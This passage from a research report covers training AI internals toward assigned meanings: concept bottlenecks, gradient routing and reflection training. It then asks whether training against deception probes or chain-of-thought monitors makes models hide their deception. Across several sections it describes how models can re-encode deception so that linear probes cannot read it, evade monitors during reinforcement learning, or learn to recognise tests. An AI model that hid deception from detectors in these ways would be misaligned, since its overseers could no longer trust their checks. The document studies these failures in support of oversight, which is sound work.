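They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without this term, then used the lens readings to outline objects that a phrase described. On the dataset that was hardest of the three for the original model, the overlap with the true outline was 52.4% before fine-tuning, 53.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.1% with the extra term. Accuracy on general questions about pictures did not fall. The model also located object centres more accurately on 1,500 new images with object categories absent from the training data, with a median error of 6.30 pixels instead of 6.95. It gave these locations as text, which suggests that it uses the supervised patch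 vectors and doesn't merely display a label in them.

This training needs someone to draw boxes around objects. The loss term for a patch inside the box is lowest when "cat" has all the probability and "kitten" has none, although Esmaeilkhani and Latecki write that the loss does not suppress related words such as "kitten". Words with similar rows may still rise together at first. Because the target is a particular word, the lens will tend to show that word and not everything the patch contains.

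Forcing a component's output to decode into words can also go wrong. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tried this by tying the output of attention heads to the token embeddings. The heads collapsed to a constant output, which was perfectly readable but carried no information about the text. A head can lower the loss on almost any text by adding a vector that encodes each token's overall frequency, and it can do this without responding to its input.

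### Scoring a unit's form

Oskin therefore left the heads' outputs free and restricted what the heads detect. A sigmoid function squeezes each detected value v into the range from 0 to 1, and a penalty on v(1 − v) pushes it towards one end, so that it resembles a "no" or a "yes". The penalty has a flaw, which *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, by the same researcher, traces to an identity. If v has mean μ over the training text, then

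average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

A useful detector that outputs 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. A unit that always outputs 0 also has zero penalty, and gradient descent often produced such units. Adding a term that penalizes units with too little variance solved the problem. In the resulting model, 78% of the values that the feed-forward layers combine, and 50% of the attention values, were decisive and depended on context. The model performed about as well as a conventional one.

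None of these terms specifies what a unit should detect, so a researcher still has to find out by looking at the texts that activate it, as with the hidden units in the family-tree network. Only about half of the feed-forward units had outputs that decoded to a recognizable category of words. Developers need labels to choose a unit's meaning in advance.

### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use such labels and also force the network to use the labelled quantities. One part of the network looks at a picture of a bird and outputs a number for each of a list of concepts, such as "has wings" or "has a red breast". Another part receives only those numbers and names the species. The loss is

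L = L_species + λ Σ_i ℓ(ĉ_i, c_i)

where ĉ_i is the network's probability for concept i and c_i is the label that a person gave. If the second part is linear, the score of each species is a weighted sum of concepts, and a user can correct a mistaken concept and see how the answer changes.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways to train the two parts:

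- In independent training, the species classifier learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns on its own, and the classifier then learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn together from the weighted sum above.

Whichever way developers choose, they have to pick concepts that are sufficient for the task and label the training examples with them. If two species have the same label for every concept, a classifier that uses only those labels can't tell them apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the chosen concepts therefore limit the possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

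### How a concept leaks

In practice, the network often does tell such species apart. Suppose two equally common species both have wings, and no other concept on the list separates them. The concept predictor could output 0.97 for "has wings" on one species and 0.93 on the other. Both numbers count as "yes", but the classifier can learn that anything above 0.95 means the first species. Researchers call this leakage.

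Joint training rewards this signal. The concept loss is −ln 0.97, or 0.030, for the first species and −ln 0.93, or 0.073, for the second. The average is 0.021 higher than if the prediction were 0.97 for both. But the signal lets the classifier replace an even guess, which has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693, with a nearly certain answer, so the total loss falls unless λ is above about 33. A narrower gap, such as 0.970 and 0.969, would add even less to the concept loss and would still work as long as the classifier could detect it.

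Leakage doesn't require joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues also found it in sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives a gradient from the species loss. The predictor may make more confident predictions about wings for a species that usually photographs well, and the classifier can use that difference. The predictor's output still has the meaning the loss assigns, the probability of a "yes" label, but it also carries information about why the probability is high or low.

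*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the species for someone who knows the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the network's values. In the example, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty between the two species, and the values 0.97 and 0.93 remove it, so the leakage is one bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates information about the task from information about other concepts, such as the breast colour that the value for "has wings" might reveal.

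*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds in four designs, with one training run per design. The figures show how much more information a predicted concept carries than its true value would.

| Design | Extra information about the label | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
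| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for information beyond the concept itself. The energy-based design has almost no leakage, but this is because it predicts the label from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model relies on the concepts to predict the label.

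Leakage measurements are uncertain. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a leakage measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the conditions. Their estimates depended on the kind of classifier they used to look for the extra information, and some classifiers gave less stable results than others.

One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the classifier receives it. Then 0.97 and 0.93 both become 1, and the classifier can't tell them apart. A jointly trained network could still separate the two species by outputting "no wings" for one of them, but this would require lowering that output to 0.5, where the concept loss is 0.69. By the same calculation as before, this no longer reduces the total loss once λ is above about 2. Checking the concepts against their labels would also reveal the wrong answer, whereas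 concept accuracy stays perfect when the network uses 0.97 and 0.93. Independent training helps too, because a classifier trained only on true concept labels has no chance to learn to use small differences between concept values.

Both remedies can lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs therefore add a side channel that passes unlabelled information directly to the classifier. The labelled concepts may then leak less, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts the side channel as another route for leakage. The classifier could rely on the side channel instead of the concepts.

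### Hidden reasoning with written targets

In a chain of thought, a model has to turn each step into tokens. Some researchers skip this by feeding the model's last hidden vector back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps before it writes an answer. Coconut, an early method of this kind, scores only the answer, so the hidden steps have no training target. Its successor, CODI, adds a training signal from the written reasoning as a whole, but doesn't specify which written step each hidden step should contain.

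Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that Coconut became unstable as they added hidden steps. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics generally rose from one step to four, then fell to 12.5% with five. In the failed model, the hidden vectors had become almost identical. Decoding them through the output layer produced mostly numbers and almost no operators, such as plus and minus. The vectors might have encoded operators in a form the output layer couldn't decode, but the drop in accuracy suggests that the information was gone.

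SIM-CoT gives each hidden step its own target. During training, a second language model receives the hidden vector z_k and has to write out step k of a worked solution, such as "12 × 3 = 36". With s_k for that written step, a for the answer and x for the question, the loss is

L = −λ₁ Σ_k ln p(s_k | z_k) − λ₂ ln p(a | x, z_1, …, z_K)

The gradient passes from the second model through z_k into the first. Developers then discard the second model or keep it to inspect the hidden steps.

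With GPT-2, the extra loss raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%. Ordinary written reasoning reached 42.7% and needed more than twice as many tokens. The gain over CODI was only 0.6 points on GPT-2, but 3.0 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Training also remained stable with 8 and 16 hidden steps, where earlier methods collapsed. The internal target improved the model's answers, probably because the answer alone was too weak a signal to train a sequence of hidden steps. But training requires a worked solution for every problem and a second model of the same design.

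The assigned meaning belongs to the text the second model writes, for the same reason it belonged to q in the first example. The second model is a full language model, so it could learn to read z_k in almost any code. It can also do some of the calculation itself, so it could write "= 36" even if z_k held only 12, 3 and a multiplication sign. z_k also has hundreds of entries, so it has plenty of room for information that never appears in the written step.

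### A language model with a concept module

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to a general language model, Steerling-8B. Its developers needed labels for far more concepts than anyone could annotate by hand, so they extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text in chunks.

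The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding. It passes on a sum of three parts: vectors for the known concepts, vectors for "unknown" concepts that training discovers without labels, and a residual for whatever is left. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit splits the same way:

z_y = Σ_i c_i (e_i · u_y) + s · u_y + r · u_y

Here u_y is the unembedding row for token y, c_i is the strength of known concept i, e_i is that concept's vector, s is the sum of the unknown concepts' vectors, and r is the residual. The training loss is the ordinary task loss plus an interpretability term. A user can see how much each known concept contributed to a word, and can raise or lower c_i to steer the text.

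Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effect of the module with the effect of less training. Guide Labs tested the module's effect more directly by training models of many sizes with and without it. The module made the models somewhat worse, but the gap did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately and sent more of their prediction through concepts instead of the residual.

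The split of each logit is exact, but it explains only the last step. It can show that a concept such as "medicine" raised the score of "dose", but not how the transformer layers detected the concept. The labels come from an automatic annotator, so a known concept represents whether the annotator would tag a chunk with it, including when the annotator is wrong.

The unknown part raises the problem of side channels again. Earlier generative models with concept bottlenecks added a loss to make the unknown vectors perpendicular to the known ones, so that each part would encode something different, but perpendicular directions can still carry the same information. For example, if every activation has the form (a, a), the two coordinate directions are perpendicular but always hold the same number. A model could therefore keep a copy of "medicine" in the unknown part and rely heavily on it.

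### Choosing where learning happens

Gradient routing assigns a role to part of a network without setting a target for it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward computation as it is and multiply the gradient at chosen activations by a mask:

derivative used in training = m × (∂loss / ∂h)

The mask m depends on the data. When m is 0 for an activation, the example can't change the weights through that activation, and when m is 1, learning proceeds as usual.

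Researchers trained a 20-layer language model with a gradient mask that let layers 6 to 18 learn only through the first coordinate of the residual stream whenever the next token was "California". After training, the tokens whose unembedding rows lay closest to that coordinate were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Adding a single number to the coordinate made the model write about California. The mask tied California to this particular coordinate, which the ordinary loss could not have done because rotating the residual stream leaves that loss unchanged.

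The concept that ended up in the first coordinate was broader than its label, since it included "Oregon", which nobody had routed. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and consider it useful because a few labels can be enough to gather a whole topic in one place. It also makes the coordinate's meaning less exact. Gradients from other tokens could still flow through every coordinate, including the first, so a large value there may not always relate to California.

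Absorption matters most for removing dangerous knowledge when some of the relevant text is unlabelled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the gradients of weights instead of activations. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, directed what it learned from biology articles into a reserved set of neurons and attention heads, and then deleted that set. This removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering out the articles, but the model learned general knowledge 6% more slowly. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, knowledge from unlabelled Spanish text leaked into the other weights, and the leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

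AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several removable modules, one for each category of knowledge, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models. Each module has a known purpose, but the individual activations inside it are no easier to interpret than before.

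### Training what the model would say if interrupted

Counterfactual reflection training also sets no direct target for the activations, and it needs no new components. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of words it could say, then training what it would say in a situation should change how it thinks in that situation.

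The researchers took ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut the transcript off at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the target reflections, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply them to the case. They removed the principles from the prompt before training and computed the loss only on the reflection.

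This can affect uninterrupted behaviour because a transformer's activation at one position depends on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the activations over the transcript are the same whether or not a question follows. The tokens of the reflection draw on those activations through attention, and the gradient flows back along the same path. If the model learns to represent "honest" in the transcript's activations because that makes the reflection easier to predict, the representation will also be there when no question follows. The loss doesn't require this, because the model could have learned to compute everything after the question arrived. Only an experiment could show which it learned.

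The researchers ran two tests in which they did not ask the model to reflect. In one, the model had to write a progress report based on long transcripts, 27 in all, in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one. In the other, the model received a hidden instruction to mislead the user in 100 role-plays, for example by overstating a legal risk to raise a lawyer's fees. Another model graded the answers from 0 for full honesty to 1 for full deception.

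After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the Jacobian lens before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test | Original | Trained | Original, vectors removed | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
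| Hidden instruction to mislead | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the bug test, removing the vectors had no effect on the original model but cancelled most of the trained model's improvement, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on the new representations. The other test is less clear, because removing the vectors made both models more deceptive. The trained model's deception score was 0.33 lower than the original's with the vectors in place and still 0.25 lower with them removed from both. By that comparison, about three-quarters of the improvement came from something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it came from representations outside their word list or from changes that the lens doesn't capture. Fine-tuning on thousands of pages about honesty might also have made the model more honest in ways largely unrelated to what it would say if interrupted.

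## Whether a supervised internal signal still counts as evidence

An auxiliary loss can give an internal signal an assigned meaning. Developers may want to use that signal to check the model, for example to see whether it is deceiving its users, but the signal may be poor evidence because training has shaped it.

### Training a reading to be right or to be low

Suppose a probe reads an activation and outputs q, the probability that the model is being deceptive. Developers can put q into the loss in two ways. If they have labelled examples of deception and honesty, they can train q to match the labels, as a concept bottleneck does with "has wings". But developers who find deception usually want to remove it, so they may instead add a penalty such as

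−ln(1 − q)

The penalty treats every example as if it were labeled "honest", so it is lowest when q is 0 everywhere, whether or not the model is deceptive.

A deception probe is informative because its reading depends on whether the model is deceptive. If it flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones, a deceptive model is 16 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. Training that penalizes high readings rewards any change that lowers them. The model may stop deceiving, or it may keep deceiving with activations that the probe does not respond to.

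The second outcome can be easy to reach. Suppose that deception adds (3, 0) to an activation and the probe reads the first entry. If the earlier layers change so that deception adds (0, 3) instead, and the later layers change to use the second entry, the probe's reading falls from 3 to 0 while the model's outputs stay the same. The ordinary loss is the same for both encodings, so even a small penalty on the probe's reading can make training favor the second.

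Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, and people study M with an interpretability technique T. Mowshowitz says developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to find out when the model is misbehaving. He calls training on T "the Most Forbidden Technique", and the name has stuck. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the rule in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

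### Discarding models or training them

A developer can use a detector without training on it, by discarding the models it flags. MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that the two uses have quite different results. Suppose a donor wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate a sentence. If the donor stops strangers in the street, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But people who speak no French will look up the translation if the donor advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster. Success is good evidence that someone speaks French only when people have had no chance to prepare.

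Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a hidden fault. A detector catches 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. One developer discards every flagged model. Another trains the flagged models until they pass. This training removes the fault from 70% of the faulty models that the detector caught, but the other 30% keep it in a form that the detector misses.

| | Bad models | Good models | Share that are bad |
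|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After discarding flagged models | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| After training flagged models until they pass | 44 | 956 | 4.4% |

The 44 bad models in the last row are the 20 the detector missed at the start plus the 24 that learned to hide the fault.

Neither developer has any flagged models left, but only the first learns something from a pass, which lowers the chance that a model is bad from 10% to 2.3%. After the second developer's training, all 1,000 models pass, so a pass no longer helps to separate the 44 bad models from the 956 good ones. The detector would also flag nothing if training had left all 100 bad models in place.

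If a share h of the caught models hide the fault, training leaves 20 + 80h bad models in 1,000. That beats discarding only if h is below about 3.6%.

### What the numbers depend on

The 30% is invented, and the comparison rests on several other assumptions. Training the flagged models does no harm to the good ones among them. The candidates are independent of one another, and the developer can afford to discard one in eight. The result also depends on how many candidates are bad to begin with. In general, training wins only if h is below

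((1 − c) / c) × (D / (1 − D))

where c is the share of bad models that the detector catches and D is the share of all candidates that the developer would discard. The next table keeps the same detector, and the same 30% hiding the fault, but varies the starting share.

| Bad at the start | Bad after discarding | Bad after training | Training wins if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
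| 50% | 17% | 22% | 18% |
| 90% | 65% | 40% | 66% |

When most candidate models are bad, discarding the ones that are detected leaves only a few good models among the undetected bad ones. Training does better in this case because it turns many bad models into good ones, though a developer should be very reluctant to use a model produced by either method.

In MacDermott's example, 90% of models start out misaligned, and the test is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. Discarding the models that fail reduces the misaligned share to 50%. MacDermott assumes that training against the test leaves it at 90%, reasoning that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour that passes. By the formula above, training would leave a smaller misaligned share than discarding if fewer than about half of the caught models hid the fault. MacDermott accepts that the figure for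 training is an intuition, since nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the path gradient descent takes.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes the comparison using odds. The odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test, multiplied by how much more likely a good model is to pass than a bad one. In the first example, the odds start at 9 to 1 and a good model is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely to pass, so the odds after a pass are about 43 to 1. Training raises the starting odds to about 22 to 1 but reduces the multiplier to 1. It would have to raise the starting odds by a factor of 4.75 to match the result without training.

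According to the reply, this can happen, especially early in training, when a model is too weak to fake the test and its values have not yet settled. The reply includes no experiment measuring how often it happens. A further point in the reply is that a developer who can afford only one large training run has nothing to gain from a plan that involves discarding it.

Candidates are unlikely to be independent, as commenters on both posts objected. Suppose one recipe produces all the candidates, and there is a 10% chance that the recipe is bad and so every candidate is bad. Training new candidates until one passes then achieves nothing, because even a bad recipe produces a passing model after five attempts on average. But one flagged model raises the chance that the recipe is bad from 10% to 64%, and a second raises it to 97%. The developer should then change the recipe. *When is it better to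 train on the alignment proxy* recommends using good detectors mainly this way, on trial runs that show which training ideas to drop.

### Meaning and independence

A signal loses its meaning when its reading no longer corresponds to the property it is supposed to measure. It can also lose its independence, if training would have produced the same reading whether or not the property was there. Debates about this subject often confuse the two.

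Drift during training can make a probe's output lose its meaning without teaching the model to evade the probe. Suppose a developer trains a model on new tasks without using the probe, and the model's representation of deception happens to move from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The frozen probe stops working, but because no part of the loss rewarded the model for evading it, the developer can refit it on labelled examples of deception and trust it about as much as before.

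A signal can also lose its independence and still be correct. If training had fixed all 80 of the caught models in the first example, a pass would be correct for 980 of the 1,000 models. But the developer would need other evidence of this, because the detector would pass all 1,000 whether or not training had fixed those 80.

New labels can restore a signal's lost meaning, but restoring its independence requires a measure that training has not influenced. For "has wings", new labelled pictures provide such a measure, because anyone can use them to check whether the network's concept values match the birds. Leakage may add other information to those values, but a supervised internal signal of this kind is still good evidence about the picture.

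Deception is harder because people cannot label the important cases. Developers can tell a model to lie and fit a probe to the resulting activations, but a model that deceives them without being told to may represent deception differently. Like the people watching the vault, developers can label cases reliably only where nothing has fooled them.

### Behaviour is a proxy too

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda objects to a blanket ban on using internals in training. All training optimizes a proxy for what developers want. Good behaviour during training is a proxy for good behaviour later, yet hardly anyone objects to training on it. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Using internals might even make some goals easier to specify, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons and not just because it has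 recognized a test.

One commenter answered that the order of the checks matters. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then activations that training has not targeted. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad signs disappear, the model may have learned to hide them, and the developer has no other signal left to check. On this view, it doesn't matter that behaviour is also a proxy, as long as a better proxy is kept out of training.

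Wentworth accepts the parallel between behaviour and internals but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), Wentworth objects even to training on people's judgements of a model's outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to notice. The parallel alone therefore doesn't show whether developers should be more relaxed about internals or more worried about behaviour.

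Nanda also replies that interpretability includes many techniques, which need not all fail at once. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work, and a model that evades a probe for one concept may still be readable on others. This is plausible, but Nanda acknowledges that nobody yet knows how correlated these failures are.

Nanda is also not convinced that there is much to protect so far. In February 2026, Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector and regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. The commenter worried that if a method is useful, companies will assume it does not cause hiding until someone proves that it does. Nanda thought outsiders could easily do that research and saw this as a reason to study the subject.

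Nanda does see a particular danger in refitting a probe regularly during training. A frozen probe discourages only one code, so the model can move deception from the first entry to the second, where a new probe will find it. If developers then penalize the second entry too, training favors codes that no linear probe can read. The model might represent deception as (3, 3) or (−3, −3) and honesty as (3, −3) or (−3, 3), which is exclusive-or again and can't be separated by a linear probe.

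Another commenter doubted this, asking why the next move would be different if the model had so far only moved deception from one linear code to another. Nanda answered that each refit adds pressure against being readable by probes at all, and that enough pressure will eventually make the deception unreadable to them. But Nanda also expects refitting to make the training more effective at removing the fault, so refitting involves a trade-off.

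### Working with the gradient

*Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by Thomas McGrath, co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the company's more ambitious plan for using internals in training. Goodfire aims to look at what each piece of training data would teach a model and let the model learn only part of it.

McGrath's example is a text that does basic mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would teach the model both the mathematics and the voice. To predict this before training, Goodfire computes the dot product of each feature direction found by a sparse autoencoder with the gradient in the residual stream, weighted by how active the feature is. This gives a list of features that training on the text would affect, some related to mathematics and some to pirates.

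Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not stop the model from learning pirate speech. Pirate speech still lowers the loss on the training data, so the model learns to produce it through other directions. McGrath concludes that a method should not work against what gradient descent trains the model to do, and names gradient routing among the inspirations for methods that avoid this.

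Nanda explains that this might work because gradient descent tends to favor whichever change is easiest to learn. Suppose that evading a detector would raise the model's ordinary loss by 0.3, because the model would have to rearrange its activations, while removing the fault would raise it by 0.1. Training should then remove the fault. If the task is nearly impossible without the fault, so that removing it would raise the loss by 2, training should lead to evasion instead. A detector can therefore be far from perfect and still be useful in training, as long as an acceptable alternative is easier to learn than evasion.

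But developers have to know that such an alternative exists, and they can't estimate how hard it would be for a model to use a way of hiding that they haven't thought of. A participant in the discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that the selection pressure moves into the parts of a model that people do not know about or fully understand.

Goodfire blocks the simplest kind of evasion by applying the probe to a frozen copy of the model, which processes the text written by the model in training. Changes to the trained model's activations then affect the probe's output only if they change the text. The text itself could still fool the probe, but Goodfire reports that the method has held up well in its work on hallucinations.

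McGrath also suggests training with some tools and testing with others. Training tools have to use little compute because they run at every step, whereas a developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once. Sparse autoencoders would suit training, and activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length would suit testing. McGrath acknowledges that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent things. If the model's representations stop fitting those assumptions, the tools could all fail together. An expressive tool may also have its own blind spots, like the oracles that failed to name a secret present throughout their training.

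### Keeping the reward away from the beliefs

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, barring some very distant advance in interpretability, but thinks that a different kind of system could avoid the problem. His idea is inspired by compassion, since people seem to react innately to a friend's suffering even when they only believe that the friend is suffering far away. If so, some part of the brain must read a person's learned beliefs and use them to set a reward, as a probe in a reward function does.

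In Byrnes's simplified picture, beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. Beliefs improve through prediction errors, while rewards change the scores that desires assign to each thought or plan. The score is w·b, where b is the vector that represents a plan and w is a set of learned weights. A detector reads b and lowers the reward, which changes w, but nothing in this process directly changes b to make it harder to read.

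Shortly after publishing the post, Byrnes added that this was too simple. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the detector. Successful deception earns 1 point, detected deception loses 2, and honesty earns 0.5.

| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deception that the detector catches | −1 |
| Honesty | 0.5 |
| Deception that the detector misses | 1 |

Whenever the system tries the undetected plan, the reward makes it more likely to try it again. The system might also reach that plan gradually, through plans that are partly hidden and partly rewarded. The separation only prevents the reward from directly creating an undetectable plan where none existed. Byrnes still considers this approach much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, but does not claim that it would work.

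Reinforcement learning gives language models part of this protection. If y is a text that the model writes, R(y) its reward for the task and r(y) the probe's reading, the usual algorithms change the weights in the direction

Σ_y p(y) (R(y) − λ r(y)) ∂ln p(y)

They treat r(y) as a fixed number, so they make texts with low readings more probable without calculating how the activations could change to lower r(y). When developers instead put the probe directly into the loss, the gradient passes through the probe and shows which change in the activations would lower the reading.

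The protection is partial because a language model has no separate weights for beliefs, so an update that makes some text more likely can also change the activations that produce it. Nanda finds this version less worrying, although it might still break the probe. A commenter guessed that it could be worse, because a model that learns to evade a probe without its gradient may learn a method that also works on other probes.

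A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using gradient routing to build the missing separation, so that rewards based on a detector would update only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody has shown that a language model has such parameters, or that developers could create them without making the model less capable.

### Detectors that survive training

The argument against training on a detector would not apply if the detector stayed accurate under that training. Evan Hubinger calls this property "robust-to-training transparency" in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Suppose researchers' tools show that a model cares about gold coins, and they add a loss term that rewards the model when the tools show it doesn't care. If the tools were robust, training would produce a model that really doesn't care about them. In the numerical example, a robust detector would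 catch every fault, and h would be zero.

In 2022, Hubinger described progress towards such tools as "essentially nonexistent" and thought the best way to build them would be to understand gradient descent's changes to a model as they happen. Researchers who knew why a training step had changed a parameter could tell whether the model had become more transparent or had just exploited a flaw in the tool.

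The tool's coverage would also matter, because safety depends on showing that no part of the model is dangerous, which is harder than showing that one attention head is harmless. The hardest case is a model that is trying to avoid detection. Hubinger expects such a model to be harder to guard against than gradient descent, which is a simple process of small steps, although gradient descent has more direct access to the model's internals.

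For that reason, Hubinger proposes looking for something that deception requires and training it away before deception develops. A model that plans only a short way ahead, for example, might be unable to deceive its developers for long. The method fails if a model can learn to deceive without the thing developers removed.

Robustness is also a matter of degree. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that developers could study removing misalignment by training against their detectors, and that this would be more useful with more robust detectors. The 3.6% threshold indicates roughly how robust a detector may need to be when most candidates are already good.

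### Keeping one measure out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that there is no strong reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on the chain of thought. But he thinks developers must keep at least one measure out of training, along with anything remotely similar to it, and that the chain of thought is the best candidate.

The condition about similar measures matters a lot. Suppose the developer in the first example has a second detector with the same error rates, and the two detectors' mistakes are independent before any training. The developer could use both detectors only to discard models, or train on the first and then discard any model the second flags.

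| How the developer uses the detectors | Bad models among those kept |
|---|---|
| Discard with the first, without using the second | 2.3% |
| Discard with both | 0.5% |
| Train on the first, then discard with the second | 1.0% |
| The same, but faults hidden from the first are also hidden from the second | 3.0% |

If the second detector still detects what the first one misses, training on the first works fairly well, and the developer discards only about 8% of the models instead of 18%. If whatever evades the first also evades the second, the developer ends up with more bad models than by discarding with a single detector and never training on it. So having many tools, as Nanda and Goodfire propose, helps only to the extent that the tools fail independently. Developers could estimate how independent they are by training against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become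 at finding the faults that remain.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using some measures in training and reserving others for evaluation. Keeping the two groups separate may be difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can unintentionally put training pressure on a reserved measure. For example, training a model on honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving, might teach it to recognize tests. Good behaviour in later tests would then be weaker evidence, even if none of those tests had appeared in training.

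Discarding models can also cause this problem, though to a lesser degree. MacDermott notes that developers usually choose new ideas based on how earlier ones scored, rather than at random. Over many rounds, they can therefore end up with models that suit the test. This pressure is much weaker than a gradient because each round gives the developers only a score, without a direction in which to change the weights.

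## What happened when models were trained against probes

When developers penalize a probe's reading during training, they may remove the unwanted behaviour or only hide it from the probe. Several teams have tested this since 2025. In some experiments the probe stopped tracking the behaviour within 50 training steps, while in others the behaviour improved and the probe kept working. Much of the difference comes from how developers use the reading in training.

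### Direct and indirect pressure

Training against a probe puts direct pressure on the activations when the gradient passes through the probe, and only indirect pressure when the probe's reading is part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The table shows an invented example of indirect pressure. The model writes four responses to a coding task, and the reward for each is 1 for passing the tests, minus the probe's reading. Training makes responses with rewards above the average of 0.4 more likely.

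| Response | Passes the tests | Probe's reading | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Shortcut that the probe flags | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Shortcut that the probe misses | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Honest attempt that fails | No | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Training makes the honest solution more likely, but also the shortcut that the probe missed.

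Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models, put no direct pressure on the activations to evade the probe. Let p(y) be the probability of response y, R(y) its reward for the task, r(y) the probe's reading and λ the weight of the penalty. If the probe reads the model under training, the exact derivative of the average reward has two parts:

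Σ_y (R(y) − λ r(y)) ∂p(y) − λ Σ_y p(y) ∂r(y)

The second sum measures how the reading for a fixed text would change with the weights. Policy-gradient methods leave it out.

A probe can still fail under this indirect pressure. The model may learn to write deceptive text that the probe would score low even on the original model's activations, or its activations may change as a side effect of other learning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* confirms that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors.

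### Gradients through frozen and refitted probes

The most detailed of these tests of direct pressure is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen published in September 2026. For the harmfulness experiments, they used two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse.

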